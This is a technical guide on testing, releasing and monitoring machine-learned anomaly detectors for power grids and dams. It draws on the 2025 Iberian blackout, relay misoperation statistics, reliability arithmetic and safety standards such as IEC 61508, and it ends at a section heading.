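Unlike dam engineers, grid engineers have plenty of real failures, mostly short circuits, to test a detector on. But the grid keeps changing. Operators switch lines in and out every day, and new solar farms and data centres connect every year, so last winter's test result may not hold this summer. Grid detectors also do several jobs, with deadlines that range from weeks to hundredths of a second, and good results in one job are little evidence that a detector will do well in another.

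### Bad measurements

A state estimator, the program that calculates voltages and flows across the network, can find a faulty meter only because the network has more meters than the calculation needs. Suppose one line brings 100 MW into a substation and two others carry away 60 and 40 MW. If the meter on the first outgoing line reads 70, the readings no longer balance, but any of the three meters could be at fault. A reading of 59 from a meter at the far end of that line shows that the 70 is wrong.

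The standard check adds up the squared residuals, after dividing each by the normal error of its meter:

J = Σ (residualᵢ / σᵢ)²

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i's error. With 50 measurements and 30 unknown quantities, 20 measurements are spare. If all the meters work properly and their errors follow a bell curve, J exceeds 37.6 only 1% of the time. When J exceeds 37.6, the program usually removes the measurement whose residual is largest relative to its expected spread, then solves again.

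The residual check fails where only one meter gives information about a quantity. The estimate then matches that meter's reading, so the residual is zero however wrong the reading is. A learned detector can compare the reading with past values for the same hour and weather, which is probably the best reason to use one here. The test should therefore report results for these meters separately.

A detector that relies on history can discard correct readings because they are unusual. When a large load disappears, SCADA may collect some readings before the drop and others after it, so correct readings disagree for a few seconds. A detector that discards them hides the event from the operators. Engineers should corrupt one meter at a time and give the estimator a wrong line status, an error that made MISO's estimator fail in 2003. They should then replay real sudden changes and count the correct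 readings that the detector discards.

### Disturbances in synchronised measurements

Phasor measurement units can reveal oscillations, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across a region. Two occurred in the half hour before the Iberian blackout of April 2025, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, had a frequency of 0.63 hertz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was at 0.2 hertz, or one every five seconds.

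These numbers limit the detector's design. Measuring the faster oscillation takes a reading at least every 0.8 seconds, so SCADA data that arrive every four seconds are too infrequent. Measuring the slower one takes a longer stretch of data, since three full swings last 15 seconds and a two-second window would never contain even one. Waiting 15 seconds is acceptable because both episodes lasted for minutes.

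Identifying the type of oscillation matters as much as detecting it. Investigators traced the faster oscillation to power electronics in one area of southern Spain, while the slower one was a well-known pattern in which large parts of the European grid swing against each other. Operators can stop the first type by finding its source, but the second requires better damping or smaller power transfers. The test should score whether the detector reports the correct type and location.

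The correct answer against which a detector is checked may be uncertain. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that investigators could not fully reconstruct the Iberian oscillations because there were too few phasor measurement units. A useful test is to remove the data from some units and check whether the detector still finds the source or abstains.

### Equipment faults

Failing insulation in a transformer may give weeks of warning, and a false alarm leads to an unneeded inspection. A broken wire lying on dry ground can kill somebody within minutes. This kind of high-impedance fault may draw only a few amperes, far less than the line's customers draw, so ordinary overcurrent relays don't respond to it. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report from a committee of relay engineers, classes using neural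 networks to detect these faults as an emerging application.

Simulated arcs are a poor substitute for real ones because the current from a fallen wire depends on the soil, the moisture and how the wire lands. Engineers can stage faults by lowering a live wire onto gravel, concrete and grass in wet and dry weather, using a line whose data was not used in training. They also need a year of recordings from healthy lines to check for false alarms, since welding machines and arc furnaces draw similarly erratic currents. If each of a utility's 500 lines gave one false alarm a year, crews would make more than one needless trip a day on average.

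### Sorting alarms with a language model

During a storm, operators may receive hundreds of alarms and need to find the few that explain the rest. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, is trying out a language model for this. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents aLLarMa, an application that lets operators ask about alarms in plain English. They can ask for voltage alarms, chattering alarms or the number of alarms in each hour. The answer includes a table, a network diagram and the model's explanation. The application can run on a utility's own server without an internet connection.

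EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says that built-in guardrails eliminate hallucinations (invented answers), but the presentation gives no accuracy figures. The public demonstration is at an early stage and covers a single substation, so it shows that the idea works in principle but not how it would perform on a regional grid in a storm. ERCOT is more cautious about language models in general. It considers them less reliable for critical applications because they are probabilistic and can handle only a limited amount of text at once.

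Even if the guardrails work, the application could retrieve real alarms that don't answer the operator's question. If the model turns "what tripped near the river since two o'clock?" into a search of the wrong substation, the resulting table will mislead the operator even though every alarm in it is genuine.

Engineers can test for this with the log of a past storm. They first mark the alarms that an operator needed to see, then word the request for a summary several ways and count the marked alarms missing from each response. They should also freeze the alarm feed and ask whether anything new has happened, because an answer of "no new alarms" would repeat the silent failure of 2003. EPRI's 2026 version also offers basic suggested actions, which need a separate test because a correct summary of the alarms can still come with bad advice about which breaker to open.

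### Deciding whether to trip a line

A protective relay detects a short circuit and opens a breaker, usually within a few hundredths of a second. Protection engineers want it to trip whenever there is a fault on the equipment it protects (dependability) and never to trip otherwise (security). These goals conflict because a more sensitive relay catches weaker faults but is also more likely to trip on something harmless, such as the surge of current when a transformer is switched on. A relay that waits for more data makes fewer mistakes, but a fault may damage equipment in the meantime.

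Engineers count a failure to trip, a slow trip and an unnecessary trip as misoperations. A misoperation can make an event significantly more severe, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). NERC tracks each North American region's misoperation rate, which is the percentage of all protection operations that were misoperations. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations, or 4.3%, in the west for the last quarter of 2025. In MRO's region, in the middle of the continent, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*.

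The regional rates count only the occasions when a relay operated or should have, so they can't be compared with an error rate across all decisions. A learned relay that was wrong in 4% of its decisions would be unusable, because a relay makes decisions all the time, almost always to do nothing. At one decision a second, it makes about 31.5 million a year. If one in a million is a false trip, the relay trips a healthy line about 32 times a year.

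To compare this with the western figure, suppose the line has one real fault a year and the relay clears it correctly:

misoperation rate = 32 / (32 + 1) = 97%

To get down to 4.3%, the relay could make only 0.045 false trips a year, or one every 22 years. At one decision a second, that is one false trip in about 700 million decisions. A real relay may make 960 decisions a second, but successive decisions use nearly the same data, so its errors cluster. Engineers should therefore count false trips per relay per year instead of measuring accuracy per decision.

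Showing with 95% confidence that a relay meets this figure takes about 66 relay-years of operation without a false trip, assuming false trips occur independently. An owner could collect these in one year by running 66 relays with their trip outputs disconnected, but one quiet year on one grid would include few of the storms that cause trouble.

Combining relays shifts the balance between dependability and security but doesn't remove the conflict. The table assumes two relays that fail independently, each missing 1% of faults and tripping falsely once every 10 years.

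| Arrangement | Missed faults | False trips in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1 |
| Either relay can trip the line | 0.01% | 2 |
| Both relays must agree | About 2% | Almost none |

If a learned model can add trips to those of a conventional relay, the owner mainly needs evidence that it won't trip healthy lines. A model that can block the relay requires evidence that it won't block a necessary trip. This evidence is harder to get because real faults are much rarer than periods of normal operation.

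NERC's protection engineers have only begun to discuss using AI. Ndusorouwa (2026), in *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*, reports that their working group brainstormed in June 2026 how AI could help with protection, and that a small team was to write a short paper. The group had also discussed an EPRI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. Such a tool may well reach service before a learned relay, because it leaves the live decision to conventional equipment and an engineer can check each setting by simulation before anyone loads it. A wrong setting can still go unnoticed until the next fault. The group planned to publish its first annual misoperation analysis, on incorrect settings and relay failures, by the end of 2026.

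### Unseen layouts and operating points

A fault can produce very different readings when a line elsewhere is out of service. Suppose a relay protects a 230-kilovolt line with an impedance of 15 ohms, impedance being its opposition to alternating current. The voltage between each wire and the ground is about 133 kilovolts, and the current in a solid short circuit is roughly

current = 133 kV / (impedance behind the relay + impedance to the fault)

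| Layout | Impedance behind the relay | Impedance to the fault | Current | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 ohms | 10 ohms | 6.6 kA | Trip |
| Normal | 10 ohms | 20 ohms, beyond the line's end | 4.4 kA | Leave it to another relay |
| Parallel supply out for repair | 20 ohms | 10 ohms | 4.4 kA | Trip |

A model trained on currents from the normal layout would treat the last fault like the one above it and fail to trip. A conventional distance relay divides the voltage at its location by the current, which gives 10 or 20 ohms regardless of the layout behind it. A model with access to the voltage might learn the same rule, but only a test on layouts absent from its training can show whether it did.

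The detector should also be tested at different operating points. Solar farms and batteries connect through inverters, electronics that limit the current they feed into a fault. A short circuit at noon on a sunny day can therefore produce much less current than the same one on a winter evening, when steam turbines supply more of the power. This can also make conventional relays operate incorrectly, so they should be tested the same way.

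Splitting the data at random hides a detector's failures on unfamiliar grid layouts, because every layout then appears in both the training and the test data. For a network of 40 lines, developers could train on the normal layout and 30 of the single-line outages, then test on the other 10 and on simulations of the 780 possible pairs of outages. They should also hold out whole days for testing, including the sunniest and the windiest.

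An average over the year can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector misses 1% of faults in familiar grid layouts and 10% in unfamiliar ones, and the grid is in an unfamiliar layout 5% of the time. Weighting the two rates by time gives an average miss rate of 1.45%. But storms cause both faults and the outages that change the layout, and if half of all faults happen in unfamiliar layouts, the detector misses 5.5% of them overall.

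### Simulated and field data

Blakely's detectors lost accuracy at a real plant, and so did EDF's forecast checker on data from thermal power stations. A grid detector may well lose accuracy too, but neither study used fault recordings from a grid, so an owner has to measure the loss.

Developers often need simulation to get enough faults for testing, but they should never merge the results from simulated and recorded faults. If a detector catches 9,900 of 9,950 simulated faults and 30 of 50 recorded ones, its combined detection rate is 99.3%, even though it missed 40% of the recorded faults.

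A simulator also leaves out any behaviour that its builders didn't know about. According to Digital Substation, at least ten generator trips in Spain's blackout did not comply with the applicable requirements. A simulation that assumed correct settings would have kept those generators connected, and a detector trained on it would have had no examples of those trips.

Field recordings capture real events, but it may be unclear what those events were. Power Magazine reports that 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants in Spain either cut their output quickly or disconnected for unknown reasons just before the cascade. Labels may improve in North America. Ndusorouwa describes plans to require more detail in misoperation reports, though the new form was not expected before 2028.

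### A cascade driven by high voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation from the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel found several causes, mainly weak voltage control, and did not list a learned detector among them. The blackout is useful for validating detectors because it was so unlike the events in their training data.

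Grids control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant absorbing 20 units at full power would absorb only 10 at half power, even if the voltage was already too high. When a plant tripped, it stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to trip.

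At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and cut off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW was lost near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more in the next two seconds. By 12:33:19 the Iberian peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. An alarm at the first trip would have given operators 22 seconds, which is too short for any manual response.

A detector that used only transmission voltages would have had difficulty raising an earlier alarm. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the Granada transformer tripped because of high voltage on its 220-kilovolt side, while its 400-kilovolt side was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the usual European limit of 420 kilovolts. Operators' calculations that morning also showed that the grid could withstand the loss of any single component.

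Learned associations could also mislead a detector. On many grids, losing generation tends to lower voltage as well as frequency, but in this event each loss raised the voltage. A classifier trained on ordinary generator trips might have classified the event as one of them, and the usual response would not have worked. Automatic load shedding operated as designed, but it was designed mainly for low frequency and could not stop the collapse.

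The best warning was probably the shrinking margin for lowering the voltage. Shunt reactors lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. The panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. A simple calculation of the remaining margin might therefore help operators more than a learned anomaly score.

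A developer could easily build a detector that raises an alarm at 10:30 that morning, when ENTSO-E's panel noted the first significant voltage variations. Before trusting it, an owner should run it on all the other mornings of the previous year and count the false alarms. The owner should also test it on an event that its developers did not use. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) describes one from three weeks later, when high voltage at 04:59 separated the country's 400- and 110-kilovolt networks. This happened before dawn, so a detector that had only learned to associate danger with strong sunshine would miss it.

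### Large loads that disconnect together

Data centres can suddenly cut their demand, which has the opposite effect to a generator trip. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) describes a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern grid that coincided with the loss of about 1,500 MW of demand. Controls at the data centres had responded to the voltage disturbance by reducing their load. Generation suddenly exceeded demand, frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to intervene, though the grid stayed under control. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's annual review, reports that two such reductions exceeded 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more exceeded 100 MW.

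In May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, about how data centres draw power. The alert covers data centres of all kinds, including those that train AI models or mine cryptocurrency. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) records that it issued the alert because planning studies had not predicted the load losses it had analysed since 2022.

Those studies rely on simulation, and a detector trained on the same simulations would have the same gap. In the 1,500 MW event, it might correctly report that a line fault had occurred and cleared, but not report the drop in demand. A model that had learned to treat a sudden change in frequency as a generator trip could mistake a surplus of generation for a shortage, and an operator who relied on it might raise generation when the grid needed less.

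The draft alert in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) lists actions that would also improve detector tests. Planners should model a data centre's computers separately from its cooling, and include the voltage at which the data centre disconnects and how long it takes to return. Grid owners should install fault recorders to capture how these sites respond to disturbances. The actions aren't mandatory, though companies had to report on their progress by 3 August.

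With that information, engineers can simulate the same line fault twice, once with the data centres staying connected and once with them dropping out, and check that the detector's output differs. They should then vary how much load drops out and how quickly it returns, since a badly coordinated return can disturb the grid again. They should test the detector separately on recordings from real sites.

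### Test matrix

The owner should set a numerical limit for each entry before testing begins. "Cannot judge" is an acceptable result in the unfamiliar conditions if the detector reports it in time for the fallback to take over.

| Task | Unseen layouts and operating points | Field recordings | Overvoltage cascade | Sudden load loss | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad measurements | Remove each line in turn, and give one breaker the wrong status | Known meter faults from a later year | Keeps genuine high readings | Keeps correct readings from before and after the drop | Faulty readings found, good readings discarded |
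| Fast disturbances | Hold out whole layouts and the sunniest days | Real oscillations and trips, with some measurement units removed | Warns while operators can still lower the voltage | Reports lost demand and never a generator trip | Share of each type found in time, false alarms a year |
| Equipment faults | Hold out whole lines and transformers | Staged faults, plus a year on healthy equipment | Does not blame healthy equipment for the high voltage | Does not mistake the drop for a broken wire | Share found on each surface or equipment type, needless inspections a year |
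| Alarm sorting | Add a new substation and change line connections | Storm logs in which engineers have marked the key alarms | Lists the earliest overvoltage trips | Includes both the line fault and the lost demand | Key alarms omitted, wrong answers, operators' time to find the cause |
| Tripping | Every single-line outage and a sample of pairs, with high and low solar output | Recorded faults and switching surges, replayed through the real relay | Stays connected up to the required voltage and duration, then trips | Trips the faulted line only, including when demand returns | Missed and slow trips, false trips per relay per year |

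## Trial running, release and later changes

Good test results don't show an owner how a detector will behave on live data, or how staff will respond to it. The safest way to find out is to increase the detector's influence in stages while the existing monitoring continues to protect the plant. Even a long trial gives much more evidence about false alarms than about missed events, because real events are rare.

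### Stages of release

| Stage | Entry condition | Records to keep | Grounds for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | A written job description, with the model and alarm threshold fixed | Every score, and every run of the test, including bad ones | A missed known event, or too many false alarms |
| Shadow running | The detector has passed replay and fault injection | Inputs as they arrived, scores, abstentions, outages and a separate list of real events | Results clearly worse than in replay |
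| Advisory use | Shadow running within the agreed limits, and trained users | What the detector showed, and what staff concluded and did | Staff drop other checks or stop looking at the output |
| Alarm that staff must answer | A working fallback, and drills completed in time | Time from alarm to action, in drills and real events | An alarm that comes late or goes unanswered |
| Automatic action | Evidence that a wrong action is tolerable in every operating condition | Every action, its effect on the plant and every override | Any harmful or unexplained action |

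In a replay, engineers feed old readings to the detector in order, as if they were arriving live. Data from the historian are often too clean for this, because staff may have corrected bad values and a reading that arrived an hour late may be stamped with the time it was measured. Engineers should use the uncorrected values and feed in each one at the time it arrived.

During shadow running, the detector receives live data, but operators don't see its output and it can't send anything to the plant. CISA prefers designs in which the plant's network pushes data out and gives the AI system no persistent access, which suits this stage. A dam needs at least a year of shadow running, to cover both high and low water, and a grid needs at least one summer peak and one winter peak.

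Engineers who review only the detector's alarms will find the false ones but none of the events it missed. To find those, they need a separate list of events, compiled from operators' logs, repair records and inspections, and they should also look closely at a random sample of quiet days. Whoever compiles the list shouldn't see the detector's scores first.

In advisory use, staff see the detector's output but continue all their existing inspections. Their actions now affect the evidence. If a team replaces part of a transformer after a warning, nobody will know whether that part would have failed, so the team should dismantle the removed part and record its condition. In a sample of cases, engineers can also record their own judgement before seeing the output, to check whether the output adds information.

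Most detectors never need to go beyond the alarm stage. When AI changes control settings, CISA advises using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person into the decision. An owner should start by allowing the AI one kind of action at one site, and the operator on shift should be able to switch it off without asking permission.

### How much a trial proves

Each real event is a demand on the detector. If the detector misses each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true miss probability is below p, the owner needs an unbroken run so long that a detector as bad as p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

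(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log (1 − p)

| Miss probability to rule out | Demands needed with no misses | Demands needed with one miss | Time for the run with no misses, at one event every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 58 years |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | About 600 years |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 6,000 years |

SIL 1, the least demanding level, requires a miss probability below 0.1, and demonstrating even that would take 58 years at such a plant.

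A perfect score on a few events is weak evidence that a detector is reliable. A detector that catches only 74% of events still has a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If it catches nine out of ten, the true rate could be as low as 61% by the same 5% standard. Ten events would also be a lot for one dam. If a dam averages one event every two years, a one-year trial has about a 61% chance of including none and so providing no evidence about missed events.

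A trial is better at measuring false alarms. If a year passes without one, the owner can be 95% confident that the long-run average is below about three a year. Four false alarms in a year are compatible with an average of up to nine, so an owner who can accept no more than four a year should extend the trial.

Demands accumulate much faster on a grid. If each of a utility's 500 lines has one short circuit a year, 299 demands take about seven months. But 40 faults during one storm occur in the same weather and on much the same network layout, so they provide much less evidence than 40 independent tests.

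### The argument that testing is not enough

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot show very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in an airliner. They argue that software fails because certain combinations of inputs trigger design faults, not because it wears out. A program that works at two water levels may fail at one in between, so engineers can't assume that it works for inputs they haven't tested. To measure its reliability directly, they have to watch it run for a very long time in conditions like those of real use.

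Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test such software before seeing it fail. If the chance of failure on a 10-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time between failures is 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

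Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't shorten the trial enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs remove faults that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

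A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm that fault could do. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time without seeing any failure that the repair caused.

Neither paper rules out modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini say that accurate predictions are often possible at modest levels of reliability, and one miss in 10 or 100 is modest by their standards. A dam owner's problem is the shortage of events. Fifty dams with one event every two years would together provide 299 demands in 12 years, but the pooled results may not hold for any one of them. No two dams are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that reliability in one environment doesn't predict reliability in another.

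According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate reliability that high.

### Getting more from few events

Simulation can supply the missing demands. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that their argument has an exception when a slow system can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because such programs are seldom real-time systems, but a dam detector that computes one score a day is similar. They also point out that testers must know the right answer for every test, which is possible with a simulated leak because the testers inserted it themselves.

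A computer could run 2,995 simulated leaks overnight. The result applies to real leaks only if the simulated ones are of similar kinds and occur in similar proportions. If 5% of real leaks are of a kind that nobody simulated, and the detector misses all of them, its true miss rate is at least 5%, however many simulations it passes.

Prior evidence, such as a careful design review or years of good results from a similar detector, can also reduce the number of demands needed. Conservative Bayesian inference combines it with the trial. Engineers state one belief they can defend, for example that they are 90% sure the miss probability is no more than 0.001. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption compatible with that belief. Here, it assumes that if they are wrong, the miss probability is just above the 0.01 they want to rule out, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. After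 n demands without a miss,

confidence = b(1 − a)ⁿ / [b(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where b is the strength of the initial belief (0.9), a is the value they believe in (0.001) and p is the value to rule out (0.01). Reaching 95% confidence takes 83 demands instead of 299. If they are only 80% sure at the start, it takes 173. If they are 50% sure, it takes 326, which is more than the simple formula requires, because the method assumes the worst about the other half.

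The added assumption is that the engineers' initial belief is justified, and a short trial can't correct it if it isn't. Ten demands without a miss raise 90% confidence only to 90.8%, so the conclusion rests almost entirely on that belief. This is a serious weakness for a learned model, because reviewers can't check its reasoning by reading it, as they can with a short program.

If protective layers fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so the owner has to prove less about the detector itself. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence for separately written versions of a program. They argue that no practical experiment could confirm it at very high reliability, and that experiments with several versions provide evidence against it.

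*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design whose structure allows an engineer to do the calculation with simple arithmetic. It pairs a complex system with one so simple that it may have no design faults at all:

probability that both fail ≤ probability that the complex system fails × probability that the simple one has a design fault

If the detector misses one event in 10 and engineers are 95% sure that a float switch's design is free of faults, the result is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. The 95% is a judgement, and the calculation still assumes that the detector's misses are independent of whether the switch's design is faulty. The owner also has to add the chance that the switch breaks.

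Adding a simple layer is probably the most convincing of these replies for a dam owner, because a technician can physically test that layer. Wetting a float switch 299 times takes a few days, though this can't show how it will corrode over the next five years. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can demonstrate higher reliability by combining different kinds of evidence, but not the extreme levels that aircraft need.

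### Monitoring drift

Drift may be too small on any one day to set off an alarm, so engineers need a check that accumulates small errors. A common one is the cumulative sum:

today's sum = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's sum + z − 0.5)

Here z is today's residual divided by its normal standard deviation, and the check signals drift when the sum passes 5. In normal conditions z averages zero, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. If drift raises every residual by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and passes 5 after about 10 days. An ordinary threshold of three standard deviations would take 44 days on average to detect the same change.

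With daily readings, the check gives a false signal about once every two and a half years if the residuals are independent and follow a bell curve. Real residuals tend to stay high or low for days, so engineers should set the limit by running the check on data from past healthy operation. They also need a second sum for downward drift. Both sums should use residuals from the original model, because retraining can hide slow damage, as with the sliding dam block.

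A sudden lack of alarms can also indicate drift. If a detector normally raises four alarms a month, independently of one another, a month with none should happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Injecting the same test anomalies every month gives more direct evidence. If the detector used to find a 3-millimetre shift and now finds only shifts of at least 4 millimetres, its sensitivity has fallen, even if its false alarm rate looks fine.

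CISA's example of a maintenance system applies a similar statistical check to the AI's output and shows the results on the operators' existing screens. A drift signal doesn't identify the cause, so a technician should first compare the sensor with a manual reading. Engineers can then check for changes around the plant, such as a new solar farm or a repaired drain. If neither explains the drift, they should investigate the plant itself before anyone retrains the model.

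### Retraining and other changes

CISA recommends continuously updating models with new plant data to reduce errors. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about repairs is a reason against this, because a retrained model is a new program, and earlier success in service is only indirect evidence about it. If a plant has one real event every two years and its detector is retrained every year, each version will usually be replaced before it faces a real event. It is better to retrain only when there is evidence of a problem, and to require every new version to pass tests on a fixed set of recorded and simulated events.

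How much validation to repeat depends on the change.

| Change | What to do before release |
|---|---|
| New alarm threshold, same model | Recount false alarms and detections on past records |
| Retraining on newer data | Repeat the replay, simulated events and fault injection, then run the new version in shadow beside the old one |
| Sensor replaced with the same type | Compare the old and new sensors while both are running, then inject faults into the new one |
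| Sensor moved, or replaced with a different type | Retrain, then validate afresh for every event that depends on the sensor |
| Higher dam, new power line or large new load | Show "cannot judge" in the new conditions until there is test evidence for them |
| New operating system, network device or historian setting | Check that stored inputs still produce the same scores, and repeat the timing tests |

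Changes in the last row are easy to overlook because the model itself stays the same. Some data historians save a new value only when it differs from the last saved one by a set amount. If an administrator raises that amount to save disk space, a slowly rising pressure will appear constant for hours and then jump.

A new version of a detector can have a higher overall score and still miss events that the old version caught. For example, if the old version catches 90 of 100 test events and the new one catches 93, the new one may have gained eight events and lost five. Engineers should examine each of those five, since one may be the kind of event the owner bought the detector to find, such as a slow leak.

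### Keeping a previous version ready

CISA advises owners to keep a record of a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup. A detector's backup should include the model file, code, software libraries, scaling factors, alarm thresholds and list of sensors, stored together under one version number. A model restored with the wrong scaling factors, for example, will run normally but produce meaningless results.

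The simplest arrangement is to leave the previous version running in shadow after each release, so that it already has the past hours of data it needs and staff can switch back to it in minutes. They should practise the switch within a set time limit. But once a technician has replaced a sensor or the dam has been raised, the old model may be less reliable than the fallback, so each version needs an expiry condition as well as a version number.

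### When to withdraw the detector

The owner should write down the grounds for withdrawal before release, when nobody has a failure to explain. Reasonable ones include:

- The detector missed a real event, or the screen showed "normal" when the detector was unfit to judge.
- Drift has continued for two weeks without an explanation.
- The detector abstains so often that staff mostly rely on the fallback anyway.
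- False alarms exceed the agreed limit, or drills show that staff no longer check alarms properly.
- The vendor reports a fault or stops supporting the product.

CISA tells owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. It also says that vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and an owner can require this disclosure in the contract.

A single miss doesn't prove that the detector is worse than promised. If the true miss probability is 0.01, there is nearly a 10% chance of at least one miss in the first ten events. But these events are rare, and waiting for stronger proof could take decades, so the detector should go back to shadow running while engineers find out why it missed the event. Any operator on shift should be able to withdraw it, but the engineer responsible for the plant should have to sign for its return.

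Some detectors should be retired permanently. If a simple regression has caught the same events as a learned model for three years, with no more false alarms, the learned model adds cost and ways to fail without adding protection.

### Reconstructing what the detector did

After an accident, investigators depend on the detector's records. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce because it depends on data, configurations and policies as well as the model. CISA recommends keeping a timestamped log of all inputs and outputs, and recording the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. The log should also include the version number, the alarm threshold in force, any reason for abstaining, and who acknowledged each alarm and what they did next.

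Lack of storage is seldom a good reason to discard a dam's instrument readings. Two hundred instruments read every five minutes produce about 21 million readings a year, which fit in less than a gigabyte. Phasor measurements take far more space, but a utility should still keep all of them for longer than an event could take to come to light. If it saved only the minutes around each alarm, it would lose the evidence of every event the detector missed.

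Owners can check their records every few months by having someone other than the developer pick a past date at random and try to reproduce that day's scores from the stored files. Tiny differences in scores between computers are acceptable if they don't change an alarm.

Most utilities may be unable to do this. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert who believes most utilities could not establish afterwards which data an AI system had used, how it had acted or why. This is one person's opinion, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. Wilden also reports that outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI at utilities, which suggests that some companies already see the gap as a practical obstacle.

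New York may produce better evidence. So far the state's action is an inquiry that relies on what utilities report about themselves, although Walton calls it an audit. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the order of 17 September 2026 gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days, or until 16 November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures. The News International reports that they must also state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

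The order's definition of AI covers learned anomaly detectors, because it includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals that people have set. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it already uses AI to find possible equipment problems before they affect customers or public safety. The regulators plan to compare the utilities' procedures with accepted frameworks for governing AI. Their concerns include configuration errors, cyber-attacks and "functional brittleness".

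The inventories could supply part of the missing count of detectors in service. As described in news reports, the order doesn't require utilities to report how many real events each system faced or missed, or whether they can reproduce a past output. Adding this information to the twice-yearly reports would give the regulator data that no single owner could collect, which it could use to calculate failure rates across many plants.

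## Standards, laws and official guidance

An owner who has tested a detector may still have to convince a regulator, an insurer or a court that the tests were sufficient, and no single document defines what is sufficient. The main safety standards set demanding rules for software, but their committees wrote them for programs whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. Official guidance from the United States and its partners deals with learned models directly, but it is voluntary and contains almost no numbers. Of the laws that matter most to grid and dam owners, only the European Union's AI Act regulates AI as such.

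### IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that carry out safety functions in any industry. The current edition of its general requirements dates from 30 April 2010, according to IEC (2010). The voting draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), describes IEC publications as recommendations and leaves certification to independent bodies. The standard is binding only when a law, a regulator or a purchase contract requires it.

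To claim conformity, a developer has to show that it has met every relevant requirement, from hazard analysis through design and testing to later modifications. Nobody can generally calculate the probability of a design fault in software, so the standard lets a developer that has met all the requirements claim the target reliability for a safety function. A conventional program can therefore support a SIL 2 claim without first handling 299 real demands with no misses. A developer that can't follow the prescribed process has to rely on statistical evidence instead, which could take centuries to collect at a dam.

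The draft excludes a system that can reduce the risk enough on its own and needs less reliability than SIL 1 requires. Some advisory detectors may therefore fall outside the standard.

IEC 61511 is the related standard for process industries such as refineries, chemical plants and non-nuclear power stations. The set on sale in February 2026 still contained the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). Developers who write safety software in general-purpose programming languages have to follow the software part of IEC 61508, so that standard largely determines how a learned model is treated. Under IEC 61511, an owner can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system, one not built to the safety standards. This limit would apply to a detector whose alarms pass through such a system, however good its test results.

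### What the 2010 edition says about AI

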